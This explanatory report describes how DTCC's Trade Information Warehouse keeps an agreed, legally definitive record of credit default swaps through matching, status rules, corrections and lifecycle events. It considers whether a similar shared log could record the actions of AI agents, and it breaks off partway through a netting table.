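# Shared authoritative trade records as a model for agreed logs of AI agent actions

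## Why trading firms share one record, and who holds records of AI agents

A shared authoritative trade record is a single central copy of a contract's terms that both sides have agreed will prevail over their own copies. The best-developed example is the Trade Information Warehouse, a database of credit derivatives. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which processes trades for the financial industry, has run it since 2006. Banks and investment funds backed the database after several years in which they were often unsure what they had agreed to, or with whom.

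Companies that use AI agents have a related problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling outside tools, with little step-by-step human direction. When an agent moves money or deletes a file, several organisations each log part of the event, but they have usually not agreed to treat any one log as final.

### What happens after a trade

Shares trade largely on exchanges, and an exchange's own books show who bought what. Many derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bond or an interest rate) trade "over the counter", meaning that two parties, called counterparties, negotiate privately. Ledrut and Upper (2007) explain in *Changing post-trading arrangements for OTC derivatives* that each counterparty often holds its own copy of the trade information, and that keeping the two copies consistent is a major challenge.

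After two traders strike a deal, perhaps by phone, each firm enters the trade in its own system and passes it to its back office, the staff who check and process trades. Some firms then quickly compare the main economic terms with the other side. The next step is the confirmation, a document with all the details of the trade. Two dealers typically each draw one up and compare them, while a dealer trading with a hedge fund usually draws it up alone and asks the fund to affirm it. Once both sides agree on the confirmation, it serves as the final record of the trade.

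A record of a contract does not stay accurate for long. A contract may run for five years or more, with payments due every quarter, and the parties may amend it, end part of it early or transfer it to someone else. In the industry, a lifecycle event is anything that changes a contract after it is made. If each firm books these events for itself, the two records can diverge at every event. Firms therefore have to reconcile their records, checking them against the other side's and resolving the differences. In 2006 DTCC described this as "continuous bilateral reconciliation for each contract", much of it by fax, email and phone. The contracts are also complicated. Ledrut and Upper cite templates with up to 10,000 fields, of which about 100 appear in any individual contract, compared with half a dozen for a typical securities trade.

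The credit default swap, the most common credit derivative, shows what a discrepancy can cost. It works much like insurance against a borrower's default. Suppose a fund buys protection from a bank on $10 million of a company's bonds for five years, at 1% a year, or $25,000 a quarter. If the company defaults and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the bank pays the fund $6 million, the difference between the bonds' face value and their market value. If the company doesn't default in that time, the bank keeps the premiums and pays nothing.

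Suppose that after two years the two sides agree to shrink the contract to $6 million. The bank records the change, but the fund forgets to. Next quarter the fund sends $25,000 when the bank expects $15,000. Back offices call this a payment break, and it reveals the mistake while only $10,000 is in question. If the company defaults before anyone notices, the fund will claim $6 million, the bank will offer $3.6 million, and they will dispute the remaining $2.4 million.

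### The backlog of 2005

Trading in credit derivatives grew too large for this way of working. *Credit Derivatives* (2007), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigation for Congress, reports that the face amount of outstanding contracts rose from nearly $1 trillion at the end of 2001 to over $34 trillion at the end of 2006. Large firms made an average of 644 trades a week in 2004 and 1,450 in 2005. Dealers still prepared each confirmation by hand and faxed it to the counterparty, whose staff compared it with their own record, signed it and faxed it back. DTCC launched an automated matching service, Deriv/SERV, in late 2003, but market participants told GAO that they still confirmed up to 85% of trades manually during 2004.

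Transfers added to the backlog of unconfirmed trades. Hedge funds often wanted to leave a contract early, and one fund told GAO that passing its side to a third party cost less than paying the original dealer's termination fee. The standard contract required the original dealer's written consent, but funds often did not ask for it, and dealers, who were competing for the funds' business, accepted the transfers afterwards. A dealer might not learn that it had a new counterparty until a premium arrived from a different firm, which could take 90 days or more because premiums were quarterly. In September 2005, transfers made up 13% of the 14 largest dealers' trading but 40% of the confirmations outstanding for over 30 days.

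By the end of that month the 14 dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than the roughly 130,000 they had made during the month. Of these, 97,650 were over 30 days old and 63,322 over 90 days old. Ledrut and Upper calculated that the missing paperwork, at 15 pages per trade, would make a pile at least 225 metres high.

Actual losses were small. Only two of the dealers GAO interviewed reported an error from the backlog that had cost $1 million or more, and they called the losses immaterial. Regulators worried that a large borrower might default while dealers were unsure who owed them money. The UK's Financial Services Authority wrote to the heads of the major dealers in London in February 2005, according to CPSS's *New developments in clearing and settlement arrangements for OTC derivatives* (2007), a report by a committee of central banks. That September, the Federal Reserve Bank of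 New York called the 14 dealers and their supervisors to a meeting.

The dealers needed regulators to push them because none of them could fix the transfer problem alone. Duffie, Li and Lubke (2010), in *Policy Perspectives on OTC Derivatives Market Infrastructure*, call it a collective-action problem. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, had written a protocol requiring consent before a transfer, but each dealer feared that competitors would gain an advantage by not adopting it. Regulators then required all the dealers to adopt it.

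In a letter dated 4 October, the 14 firms, calling themselves the Major Dealers (2005), promised to refuse transfers that lacked consent. They also promised to make full use of DTCC's matching service by the end of the month and to require their active clients to use it by mid-January. Each firm agreed to cut its confirmations over 30 days old by 30% by the end of January 2006. Further targets followed, and the dealers beat all of them.

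| Date | Target reduction | Trades unconfirmed for over 30 days | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | – | 97,650 | – |
| January 2006 | 30% | 45,288 | 54% |
| April 2006 | 50% | 27,405 | 72% |
| June 2006 | 70% | 15,997 | 84% |
| October 2006 | – | 5,558 | 94% |

Some of this was manual work, in which staff from two firms sat in one room and compared their trades until they had confirmed nearly all of them. Ledrut and Upper report that the number of back-office staff per trader rose from 0.67 in 2004 to 1.25 in 2006. Much of the rest was due to automation, as the share of trades confirmed electronically rose from 46% to 85% in 13 months. The consent protocol, under which the major dealers agreed to answer transfer requests within two hours, helped cut the number of old unconfirmed transfers from about 39,500 to about 940. The number of trades unconfirmed for over 30 days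 was back up to 11,940 in March 2007, though by then 18 dealers were reporting and monthly trading had risen by more than 80%.

All the reductions in the table came before the Trade Information Warehouse opened, so they are evidence for matching, deadlines and the consent rule, not for the warehouse. The warehouse was meant to stop records from diverging after confirmation.

### The Trade Information Warehouse

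In March 2006 the dealers made a set of commitments, welcomed by the New York Fed (2006), that included a shared warehouse. DTCC opened it that November, and every trade that firms confirmed through Deriv/SERV then went into it automatically. The warehouse gave each contract a unique reference number and updated its terms as the parties amended, transferred or ended it. DTCC described the contents as the "official legal record", a status that depends on what the users have agreed by contract. Dealers also had to load their existing contracts, around a million by GAO's account, and expected this to take until the end of 2007.

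Accounts differ on whose idea the Trade Information Warehouse was. In WatersTechnology's *STP drives creation of DTCC Trade Information Warehouse*, a DTCC executive said the aim was to process trades more efficiently and had nothing to do with regulatory compliance. Duffie and colleagues, two of whom worked at the New York Fed, write that regulators "insisted" on a central repository. Both accounts can be true, because a service can save its users money and still need a regulator to get them all to join.

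The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 with over 900,000 derivatives trades on its books. Duffie and colleagues write that by early 2010 only one of those trades had been challenged because of an open confirmation. The warehouse handled most of the payouts on credit default swaps that insured against Lehman's default, and DTCC reported no failures to perform. Duffie and colleagues think the failure could have been far more chaotic with a backlog like the one in 2005. That is a judgement about something that did not happen, but it seems reasonable.

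In January 2010 the warehouse held about 2.3 million contracts with a gross notional value of $25.5 trillion, according to A-Team Insight's *DTCC Warehouse Finally Recognised by Fed as Data Repository for OTC Instruments*. (Notional value is the amount on which a contract's payments depend, $10 million in the example above.) DTCC's *Trade Information Warehouse* now gives a figure of about $10 trillion, across roughly 70,000 accounts for counterparties in 95 countries. Despite the drop, the warehouse covers about 98% of all credit default swaps traded worldwide, according to DTCC's *CDS Top 15 Report Quarterly Apr 2026* (2026). In late March 2026 it held 1,872 contracts on the software company Oracle alone, with a gross notional value of $23.0 billion. Trading is also at a record, with $41.8 trillion of trades in 2025 and another $27.4 trillion in the first half of 2026, according to ISDA's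 *CDS Market Dynamics* (2026), which draws on warehouse data.

### Four bodies that are easy to confuse

A matching service compares two parties' separate submissions field by field and, if the required fields agree, accepts them, which completes the confirmation. Deriv/SERV did this in 2006. The main service for credit default swaps is now TradeServ, owned by the firm OSTTRA. Customers must sign up for TradeServ and the warehouse separately.

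After matching, a warehouse with legal force keeps the confirmed contract up to date through every lifecycle event. The parties have agreed to be bound by the warehouse's copy.

A trade repository serves regulators and the public. The Banque de France (2023) quotes the international definition, "an entity that maintains a centralised electronic record (database) of transaction data", and adds that repositories store and manage data but do not process transactions. Their records usually have no legal force between the parties. CPSS-IOSCO's *Considerations for trade repositories in OTC derivatives markets* (2010), a consultation paper by central banks and securities regulators, told firms to continue keeping their own records and reconciling them even where a repository exists.

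A securities depository holds shares and bonds themselves, nowadays mostly as electronic entries, and transfers them by changing the entries. DTCC modelled the warehouse's services on those of depositories, but a swap is not an asset that a third party can hold in this way. It is a promise between two named parties, and the warehouse keeps the record of the promise without becoming a party to it. (A clearing house does become a party, standing between buyer and seller and guaranteeing both. At the end of 2025 contracts with clearing houses made up 70.2% of outstanding credit default swaps, according to ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026).)

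One database can fill more than one of these roles. CPSS-IOSCO accepted that some of the data in a repository might be the official legal record, and asked each repository to make the status of its records clear. The warehouse held both kinds of record in 2010. Alongside its 2.3 million contracts, it had data without legal force on about 145,000 highly customised ones. Putting data in a central database therefore does not give it legal force, which depends on the rules that apply to each record.

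### Who holds the records when an AI agent acts

Ordinary AI agent use has no equivalent of the warehouse, and the records are about as scattered as the swap dealers' records were. The outline below simplifies how companies commonly build agents. Both the outline and the comparison with trading are original reasoning, not taken from a published source.

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer returns a damaged sofa and is owed an $800 refund but receives only $80. The customer's message went first to the agent software, the program that runs the agent step by step. The software sent the message to an AI model, with the shop's instructions and a list of available tools. The model replied with a request to use the refund tool for a specified amount. The software used the shop's credentials to send this request to a payment company, which moved the money and returned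 a result.

| Party | Part in the refund | Records it typically holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, which trained the model and usually serves it | Runs the model on each input | Inputs and outputs of the model, for as long as its terms provide |
| Agent software maker | Supplies the program that links model and tools | A step-by-step trace, if it hosts the program itself |
| Deployer (the shop), which puts the agent to work | Sets instructions, permissions and spending limits | Its settings, staff approvals and order records, and the trace if it runs the program |
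| Tool provider (the payment company) | Carries out the action | The request it received, the credentials used and the resulting payment |
| Affected person (the customer) | Bears the result | A chat window, an email or a bank statement, and sometimes nothing |

One company may both develop the model and make the software. If a deployer runs a downloadable model on its own machines, the developer may have no record at all. The affected person may be someone who never dealt with the agent, such as the owner of an account that it charged by mistake.

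Several errors could explain the missing $720. The model may have written the wrong amount, the software may have garbled it, a spending limit in the shop's settings may have reduced it, or the payment company may have made a mistake. The payment company's log can show that a request for $80 came in under the shop's credentials, but not why the amount was $80. The model developer's log can show the amount the model wrote, but not whether the request reached the payment company unchanged. To reconstruct what happened, someone has to collect logs from several firms, each with a reason to blame the others, and those logs have gaps.

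In the swap market, the bank and the fund each record the same facts about the same contract, so a computer can compare their versions field by field. But the parties to the refund mostly record different facts, and their logs overlap only where one system passes a message to another. The swap dealers were also a small group of supervised firms that traded with one another constantly. An agent, however, may use services whose owners have no dealings with its developer, and the customer has signed no agreement about records with most of the firms involved.

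It is unclear whether model developers, deployers and tool providers could keep one agreed record of what an agent did, as trading firms do for their contracts. These differences in trust, liability and data ownership may limit how much of the trading firms' arrangement they could adopt.

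## How a trade record becomes the definitive one

Two firms confirm a credit default swap in a matching service, usually TradeServ, before the Trade Information Warehouse registers it. DTCC's rules determine when the registered version prevails over the firms' own copies and when it stops doing so. A shared log of AI agents' actions would need rules on both points. (The comparisons with agents here and below are original reasoning, not taken from a published source.)

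The warehouse rules are in an appendix to the operating procedures of DTCC Derivatives Repository, a DTCC subsidiary in London. In October 2022 DTCC and OSTTRA rebuilt the warehouse and the matching service, which had shared a mainframe until then (OSTTRA, *Re-platforming of DSMatch and NCM to TradeServ*, 2022). The version of the rules that took effect on 1 May 2025 (DTCC, 2025) still has the clauses on legal status, removal and old trades from the May 2021 version (DTCC, 2021), almost word for word. DTCC's list of notices shows no later revision.

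### Matching two versions of a trade

In the earlier example, a fund buys protection from a bank on $10 million of a company's bonds. Each firm can type the trade into an on-screen form, upload it in a spreadsheet or send it directly from its own computers, according to OSTTRA's *TradeServ User Guide* (2022). If the bank submits first, it sees the trade listed as "unconfirmed". The fund sees it as "alleged", meaning that the bank has named the fund as its counterparty in a trade that matches nothing the fund has submitted. At this stage the bank can still change or cancel the trade without asking the fund.

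When the fund submits its own version, TradeServ compares the two. The fields it checks vary by product, but they include which side sells the protection, the amount, the premium rate, the company whose default would trigger a payout, and the start and end dates. If every compared field matches exactly or within a set tolerance, both firms see the trade marked "confirmed".

Suppose instead that someone at the fund typed the wrong end date. TradeServ then looks for the closest candidate among the bank's submissions and shows how well it matches as a percentage (93.10% in an example from OSTTRA's guide). The fund can open the candidate and see which field differs, but TradeServ leaves the firms to resolve the discrepancy. The fund can call the bank or, if it thinks the bank is right, tick a box to adopt the bank's value.

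The fund can also skip its own submission, open the alleged trade, review the terms and press "accept". Investment firms often do this with trades that dealers have submitted. This is the electronic form of affirming a dealer's confirmation. It saves work but is a weaker check, because a typing error by either firm shows up as a mismatch when both submit separately, whereas an error by the bank gets through acceptance unless someone at the fund notices it. Either way, the trade becomes "confirmed" and its record has the same legal force in the warehouse.

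The comparison excludes each firm's own reference number for the trade and its free-text notes about its work on the trade. Each firm can change these fields on its own, and the other firm can see all the notes except those in the comment field.

Matching is of little use unless the submissions come from the firms named in them. If a record arrives over a firm's own computer link, or through the web portal with the firm's digital certificate and password, DTCC's rules presume that the firm authorised it, and the firm cannot dispute this. A similar presumption covers records that a matching service sends on the parties' behalf. A bank therefore can't escape a trade by arguing that the employee who entered it had no authority.

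### Registration and the three statuses

Matching, confirming and registering a trade happened in one step before the rebuild. Now TradeServ sends a trade to the warehouse only after both firms have legally confirmed it, according to OSTTRA's *TradeServ eBook*. The warehouse checks the trade against its own validation rules and assigns it a unique reference number, the Trade Reference Identifier. It also gives the record one of three statuses.

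| Status | How a record comes to have it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Both firms have confirmed the trade, or the latest change to it, and it has passed DTCC's validation rules | The record is definitive and has the force of a signed confirmation |
| Uncertain | One firm has submitted a change or removal that the other has not confirmed, or the firms confirmed changes by mistake or in the wrong order and the contract's size fell below zero | The record is not definitive, and ordinary contract law decides what the terms are |
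| Unconfirmed/Alleged | The trade is in the warehouse but has not yet met the conditions for "Certain" | As for "Uncertain" |

A warehouse record replaces only the confirmation of a trade, not the master agreement, which covers all trades between the two firms. While the record is "Certain", it supersedes "any other documentation or understanding, whether written, oral or electronic" on the matters the confirmation would cover.

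Suppose the fund finds an old email in which the bank's trader offered a premium of 0.9%, while the record gives 1%. If the record is "Certain", the fund owes 1%, because a definitive record outranks other documents. The fund may still argue that the record rests on a mistake, and a court could agree. Under DTCC's revised companion procedures, effective January 2021, a firm does not give up a claim of mistake merely by submitting or confirming a record (DTCC, 2020).

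When a record is "Uncertain" or "Unconfirmed/Alleged", a court would look at the master agreement, how the firms had agreed to form contracts, and what they had said and done about the trade. Neither status means that the contract is void or that anyone disputes its terms. The firms may have a valid contract, but they would have to prove its terms with evidence other than the record.

### What happens while a change is pending

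Amendments, transfers, increases and full or partial terminations all need the agreement of the parties, and firms match them in much the same way as new trades. (For some other events, such as a default, the warehouse can update records without any submission from the firms.)

In the earlier example, the fund forgot to record that the contract had been reduced to $6 million. With the warehouse, the bank would submit a partial termination of $4 million, and the fund would see it as alleged. Under DTCC's rules, the warehouse record would become "Uncertain". Once the fund accepted the termination, the amount would change to $6 million and the record would be "Certain" again.

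If the fund never responded, the two firms would have no definitive figure, but both could see that a change was pending. If the company then defaulted, a court could still find, based on emails or recorded phone calls, that the contract was for $6 million.

Either firm can suspend the record's authority on its own, which is a weakness of this arrangement. If the bank submitted a reduction that the fund had never agreed to, the record would still become "Uncertain". The rules limit the damage by keeping the record definitive for every earlier date on which it was "Certain". The fund could therefore use the record to show that the contract stood at $10 million the day before the bank's submission, and the bank would need evidence that the two firms had agreed to a change since then.

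A shared log of agent actions would need a similar rule, perhaps a stricter one. A swap is a continuing contract, so the parties mainly care about its current terms. But disputes about an agent usually concern a single past action, and a company at fault would have a motive to contest the entry once it knew what the action had cost.

It is unclear how closely the rebuilt systems follow the rule on pending changes. According to the *TradeServ Credit FAQ* from MarkitSERV, the matching company that is now part of OSTTRA, TradeServ sends both new trades and later changes to the warehouse only after the firms have legally confirmed them. If so, the warehouse might have no record of a pending amendment and might continue to show the trade record as "Certain", although the 2025 rules still require the status to change. Waiting for confirmation also means that few new trades should now reach the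 warehouse as "Unconfirmed/Alleged", although the rules retain that status too. Transfers work differently, because a request for consent immediately reserves the amount in both systems, so the firms can't use it for another change in the meantime.

### Correcting a record

If two firms confirm something by mistake, they can "disable" it in TradeServ. OSTTRA gives the example of a $10 million contract with a mistaken partial termination of $1 million. One firm submits the request, the other accepts it, and the amount returns to $10 million as if the termination had never happened. Firms have to work backwards from the latest change. If an amendment was wrong and a correct termination followed it, they must disable the termination before they can disable the amendment.

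If both firms agree that a warehouse record or its status is wrong, they can also ask DTCC in writing to adjust it. Either method requires both firms' consent. If only one firm believes the record is wrong, it has to persuade the other or pursue a claim, because the correction clause gives DTCC no role in deciding who is right. However, if the matching service tells DTCC that it has mistakenly listed a trade as confirmed, the trade's record loses its definitive standing.

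A trade record can be corrected without erasing its history. DTCC (2010) told the US derivatives regulator in a presentation that the warehouse kept a complete audit trail of each trade and every later modification.

### Removing a record

Some changes do not fit any of the standard transactions, such as adding a contract clause for which the templates have no field. OSTTRA's guide recommends an "exit" in such cases, after which the firms generally document the contract again on paper. The record becomes "Uncertain" when one firm submits an exit, and it is no longer definitive once both firms have confirmed the exit. DTCC keeps a copy frozen at the exit date, and the firms must document any later changes themselves.

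An exit removes the record but leaves the contract in force. If the firms also want to end the contract, they add a code to the exit, and the exit then confirms that neither owes the other anything more.

The clause on legal status also stops applying to a firm's records when the firm leaves the warehouse, so they are definitive only up to the date of departure. A departure could therefore disrupt counterparties on many contracts at once, and in 2025 DTCC raised the notice period from two business days to at least five. It now lets a firm leave once another user can take over the firm's outstanding records, or once it has found another solution.

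### Loading old trades

The warehouse also had to take in contracts that firms had confirmed elsewhere, including those that predated it. DTCC calls this backloading. The firms choose a date and enter the terms as they stand on that date, after all earlier amendments and transfers. Either both firms submit matching versions, or one submits and the other affirms.

If the matching service already holds records of the trade, DTCC may be able to work out from them what the current terms should be. If so, it compares the new version with those terms and notifies both firms of any difference. The firms can still choose to load their version, so their current agreement takes precedence over what the older electronic records imply. Once loaded, the record is "Certain" and replaces the old confirmation.

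DTCC relaxed the matching requirements for these trades. Some fields are optional and serve only as information, so they never become part of the definitive record. Others are compulsory but need not match. A compulsory field of this kind becomes definitive if the two firms' entries agree. Otherwise it stays outside the definitive record, but the rest of the record is still "Certain".

Suppose the bank and the fund agree on everything in an old contract except the first payment date, which the bank enters as 20 March and the fund as 20 June. The record is then definitive on the amount, the premium and the company, but the payment date comes from the older documents. If the question comes up again when the fund transfers the contract, DTCC takes the date from the paying party's version, here the fund's, and 20 June becomes definitive for the new contract. DTCC may also require the bank and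 the fund to settle any other open fields before the transfer.

On a few points, firms can still rely on the original confirmation of an old trade, even if its record is "Certain". If the company a contract covers had merged with another before the loading date and the firms did not account for the merger, either firm can use the original confirmation to argue about which company is covered. If the contract had changed hands before loading, the original confirmation also overrides the record on the date of the original trade.

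These exceptions make the record less complete, but they probably made it feasible to load the contracts. If every field had to match, a disagreement over one old date could keep an otherwise undisputed contract out of the warehouse. The same approach could suit logs of AI agents' actions, because developers, deployers and tool providers mostly record different facts. The furniture shop and the payment company could agree that a request for $80 arrived at a certain time, and use other evidence to establish why the amount was $80.

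### Gold, bronze and copper records

The industry calls a record with the legal standing described above a "gold" record. The warehouse may also hold "bronze" and "copper" records, which do not have that standing.

Bronze records appear to go back to a service that DTCC announced when it launched the warehouse. DTCC's *Global Infrastructure Will Reduce Risk for OTC Derivatives* describes the service as a way for firms to electronically reconcile (in industry terms, "tie out") complex contracts that they could not legally confirm through Deriv/SERV. Two firms that tie out a contract learn whether their records agree, but they still depend on their paper confirmation to prove its terms.

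In its 2010 presentation, DTCC used "copper" for contracts that firms could not confirm electronically in the warehouse. "Cleared copper" referred to contracts with a clearing house that did not use the warehouse to process events and payments, then only CME, the Chicago exchange group. At the time, the warehouse held contracts with a notional value of $29.6 trillion, of which firms had confirmed $4.7 trillion, or about 16%, on paper. Large market participants had committed in mid-2009 to record all their over-the-counter derivatives centrally, regardless of how they had confirmed them. This gave regulators a view of nearly the whole market, but only gold records qualified for automatic payment calculation.

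The colours do not measure accuracy, since a gold record may contain an error that both firms overlooked and a copper one may be correct in every field. DTCC's publicity uses "golden" more loosely. *The Trade Information Warehouse* (Garratt, 2025) calls the whole warehouse the market's "golden record" of transaction data.

### A transfer to a firm outside the warehouse

Suppose the fund wants to transfer its contract, now worth $6 million, to an insurer. If the insurer uses both services, all three firms submit the transfer to TradeServ. TradeServ first compares the fund's version with the insurer's, and if the required details agree, the transfer is "matched". It then compares the result with the bank's version, and if that agrees too, the transfer is "confirmed". The old contract between the fund and the bank falls to zero, and the warehouse registers a new one between the bank and the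 insurer, under a new reference number. Because the bank has to agree before the transfer takes effect, it cannot discover months later that it has a new counterparty, as dealers sometimes did in 2005.

Now suppose the insurer has never joined. What follows is inferred from the rules, not taken from a recorded case. Without an account, the insurer cannot submit or accept the transfer, so TradeServ cannot complete the three-way match. The bank and the fund also cannot enter the new contract on the insurer's behalf, because the warehouse accepts only contracts between users.

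That restriction exists because a "Certain" record overrides a firm's own documents only if the firm agreed to this when it joined. The insurer has made no such agreement. If the warehouse held a record of the insurer's contract with the bank, the bank might feel bound by the record while the insurer relied on a signed letter with different terms.

The old record cannot stay as it is either, because it names the fund as the buyer of protection. The warehouse would keep calculating premiums for the fund to pay and, if the company defaulted, would assign the payout to the fund instead of the insurer. The bank and the fund therefore both confirm an exit, with the code that ends their obligations to each other. If only one confirmed, the record would remain in the warehouse as "Uncertain". The bank and the insurer sign a paper confirmation, and from then on each keeps its own copy and books every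 later event itself, as firms did before 2006.

If the fund transferred only $2 million of the $6 million, its remaining $4 million contract with the bank could presumably stay in the warehouse, since both firms are users. If the insurer joined later, it and the bank could backload their contract and give it a definitive record from then on.

Contracts with outsiders are a manageable exception in the swap market. By 2010 the warehouse had 1,700 customers with over 17,000 accounts, and it covered virtually all credit derivatives. With AI agents, outsiders would be involved all the time. The customer who was owed $800 has no reason to join a record-keeping scheme for payment companies and model developers. If a shared log had to drop every action that affected a non-member, it would lose many of the actions people are most likely to dispute. It might be better to keep those entries but make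 them binding only among members, so the customer could still challenge them with a bank statement or an email.

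## How the shared record follows a contract through its life

The warehouse has to record outside events as well as the changes that two firms agree between themselves, because the company that a swap covers may merge, change its name or default. To keep a single record accurate throughout the contract's life, DTCC's computers have to identify the firms, the product and the trade, and have a precise description of each event.

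### Identifying the firm, the product and the trade

A company name is a poor identifier because a large group contains many companies. When Lehman Brothers failed, some firms had swaps with two of its subsidiaries, Lehman Brothers International (Europe) and Lehman Brothers Special Financing. Other swaps insured against default by the parent, Lehman Brothers Holdings. DTCC had to treat the two kinds of contract differently, according to Finextra's *DTCC closes out Lehman bankruptcy*.

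Derivatives firms now use the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies a single legal entity. The Unique Product Identifier, a 12-character code, identifies the type of contract and what it is based on, but not the amount or price that two firms have agreed. Credit default swaps also have a "RED code" for the company they cover, and DTCC uses this code to find the contracts that a default affects.

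Each trade has a Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI), which starts with the LEI of whoever issued the identifier. In sample code from FINOS, a foundation that hosts open-source financial software, a bank with the made-up LEI "LEI3RPT0003" issues the identifier "LEI3RPT0003DDDD" (FINOS's *Event Model*). The warehouse also assigns its own reference numbers, but regulators use the UTI to recognise that two reports, perhaps in different repositories, describe the same trade.

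Both firms must report the same UTI, so only one body can create it. International guidance, which regulators have adopted with local variations, gives the job to the first eligible body on a list. If a clearing house is a party to the trade, it creates the code. Otherwise the job goes to a clearing member acting in that role, and then to the trading platform. For a private trade like the one between the bank and the fund, it may go to the confirmation service or to whichever firm the two have chosen. As a last resort, the firms reverse the characters of their LEIs and sort the results, and the firm that comes first creates the code. (The last two characters of an LEI are check digits, so the outcome is close to random.)

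A shared log of agents' actions would need a similar rule. The shop's order number, the payment company's transaction number and the model developer's request number may all relate to one refund, but none of the three firms would recognise the others' numbers.

### Describing an event in a common format

Computer systems also have to record what happens to a trade. If the bank's system labels an event a "partial unwind" and the fund's labels it a "notional decrease", someone has to translate. ISDA and the technology firm REGnosys developed the Common Domain Model (CDM), a machine-readable description of products, trades and lifecycle events, so that firms could use the same terms. In 2022, ISDA and two other trade associations chose FINOS to host it, according to A-Team Insight's *FINOS Puts Common Domain Model (CDM) 7 into Production*.

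In the CDM, an event takes a trade from one state to another. The model has nine basic operations, including creating a trade, splitting it, and changing its amount, terms or parties. Firms combine these operations to describe more complicated events. The table below shows the earlier example in which the bank and the fund reduced their $10 million contract to $6 million. The table is simplified, and the date is invented.

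| Part of the event | Content |
|---|---|
| Event date | 16 March 2026 |
| Before | A reference to the existing state: the fund buys $10,000,000 of protection from the bank at 1% a year |
| Instruction | Quantity change of 4,000,000 US dollars, direction "decrease" |
| After | A full new state: $6,000,000 of protection, with the same parties, premium and end date |
| Event type | "PartialTermination", which the software works out from the change |

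The amount in the instruction is always positive, and the direction shows whether to add it, subtract it or replace the old figure with it (FINOS's *QuantityChangeInstruction*). The firms could also enter 6,000,000 with the direction "replace".

Each event links the new state it creates to the previous state, which stays in the record. A firm can therefore trace the contract's current terms back to the original trade, even after years of events.

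It is not always possible to tell what happened from the numbers alone. A smaller amount could mean that the firms ended part of the contract or corrected a typing error. In an equity swap, it could also mean that they rebalanced a portfolio. FINOS's *BusinessEvent* gives this as an example of when firms need an extra field, "intent", to state the purpose of the change.

Some events change several trades at once. Suppose the fund transfers $2 million of its $6 million contract to an insurer. The CDM splits the trade into two copies, one for $4 million and one for $2 million. It then replaces the fund with the insurer in the $2 million copy, which also gets a new trade identifier. These steps must all happen together. If the computer created the insurer's contract but failed to reduce the fund's, the bank would appear to have sold $8 million of protection.

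FINOS released CDM 7, the current version, in July 2026, after announcing in 2025 that it would come out that November. The new version still combines a prior state with an instruction (FINOS's *Instruction*), but firms have to convert their CDM 6 data to use it with CDM 7, according to FINOS's *CDM 7 a major evolution of the Common Domain Model*. CDM 6 was only 13 months old when CDM 7 came out. At that pace, a five-year swap would outlast several versions, so anyone who keeps long-lived records in a common format also has to plan for conversions.

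Firms mostly use the CDM to report trades to regulators. ISDA (2025) counted four users of its reporting software, which is built on the CDM: JP Morgan, BNP Paribas, Banque Pictet and the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation. Another 15 firms, including DTCC and Goldman Sachs, were running trials. The firms ISDA interviewed took 12 to 21 months on average to complete implementation, partly because each had to map its own data to the model. DTCC's 2021 procedures for the warehouse rely on DTCC's own record formats and those of the matching services, so the table above may not reflect how the warehouse stores an event.

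### Payments, bulk transfers and mergers

The most common event is a premium payment. The warehouse calculates what each firm owes and offsets amounts that two firms owe each other in the same currency. For firms that use its settlement service, it then sends the net amounts to CLS, a bank that specialises in settling payments between financial firms. In 2008 this reduced 3.82 million quarterly payments worth $169 billion to 2,200 payments worth $9.8 billion, according to DTCC's *Annual Report 2008* (2009).

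A central record also makes it easier to move many contracts at once. After JPMorgan Chase rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, DTCC had to transfer about 150,000 of Bear Stearns's open swaps to JPMorgan companies. Staff at DTCC and the affected firms completed most of the work over one weekend in July. DTCC thought the transfer might otherwise have taken months.

Mergers and reorganisations can change the company that a swap covers. When Bank of America took over the mortgage lender Countrywide, DTCC updated the contracts on Countrywide to name Bank of America instead. If a company splits up, the warehouse closes each old record and opens a new one for each successor. For example, if one successor takes 70% of the obligations and another 30%, the fund's $6 million contract becomes two, for $4.2 million and $1.8 million.

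### How the warehouse handles a default

For a partial termination, only the bank and the fund need to agree. A default affects everyone with a swap on the company, and buyers and sellers have opposite interests in whether an event counts as a default. If each pair of firms decided separately, a bank might have to pay on the protection it had sold while failing to collect on the protection it had bought.

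The industry therefore leaves the decision to a Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee, made up of its own representatives. The committee applies the standard contract terms to decide whether a "credit event", such as a bankruptcy or a missed payment, has occurred. It also decides whether to hold an auction.

Under the warehouse's procedures, DTCC ranks dealers by trading volume, and the ranking helps determine which of them sit on the committees that decide whether a default has occurred. The dealers on these committees are therefore among the largest traders of the contracts in question, and they may gain or lose money from their own decision. This weakness is hard to avoid if members need expertise, and the arrangement at least gives all contracts with the same terms the same answer.

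An auction then determines how much the sellers owe. Buyers used to hand over the company's bonds and receive their full face value, but delivering bonds became impractical as trading in swaps grew. Dealers now submit bids and offers, which the administrators use to set a single price for the company's debt.

DTCC starts processing once it learns that there will be an auction. It does not judge whether the company has defaulted or whether the auction price is fair, and its procedures disclaim responsibility for both. The warehouse finds the affected contracts and calculates the payments once the auction price is published. Contracts are included by default, but either firm can opt out before a deadline.

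DTCC adopted this opt-out approach, in which firms flag only the contracts they want to exclude, after the Canadian printer Quebecor World defaulted in early 2008. That was the first default the warehouse processed, and firms had to select each contract they wanted to include. The firms that took part held nearly 90% of the eligible contracts.

The warehouse also requires the record to be "Certain". If a contract does not qualify, the seller still owes the money, but the two firms have to work out and make the payment themselves.

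### Calculating and netting the payments

The payout on a simple contract is:

payout = amount of protection × (1 − auction price)

If the auction price is 40 cents on the dollar, the bank owes the fund $6 million × (1 − 0.40) = $3.6 million. The fund owes the bank the premium that has built up since its last payment, which is $5,000 for 30 days at 1% a year, using the market's usual 360-day year. The bank therefore pays the difference, $3,595,000.

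The amount owed depends heavily on the auction price. For the newspaper company Tribune, which defaulted in 2008, the price was 1.5 cents, so the bank would owe $5.91 million before the premium adjustment. For subordinated debt of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the price was 99.9 cents, so the bank would owe only $6,000.

Firms often have several contracts on the same company, some as buyer and some as seller, because a trader can offset an old contract by making a new one in the opposite direction. Suppose the bank and the fund have three such contracts. This example again uses an auction price of 40 cents and leaves out the premium adjustments.

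| Contract | Seller of protection | Amount | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
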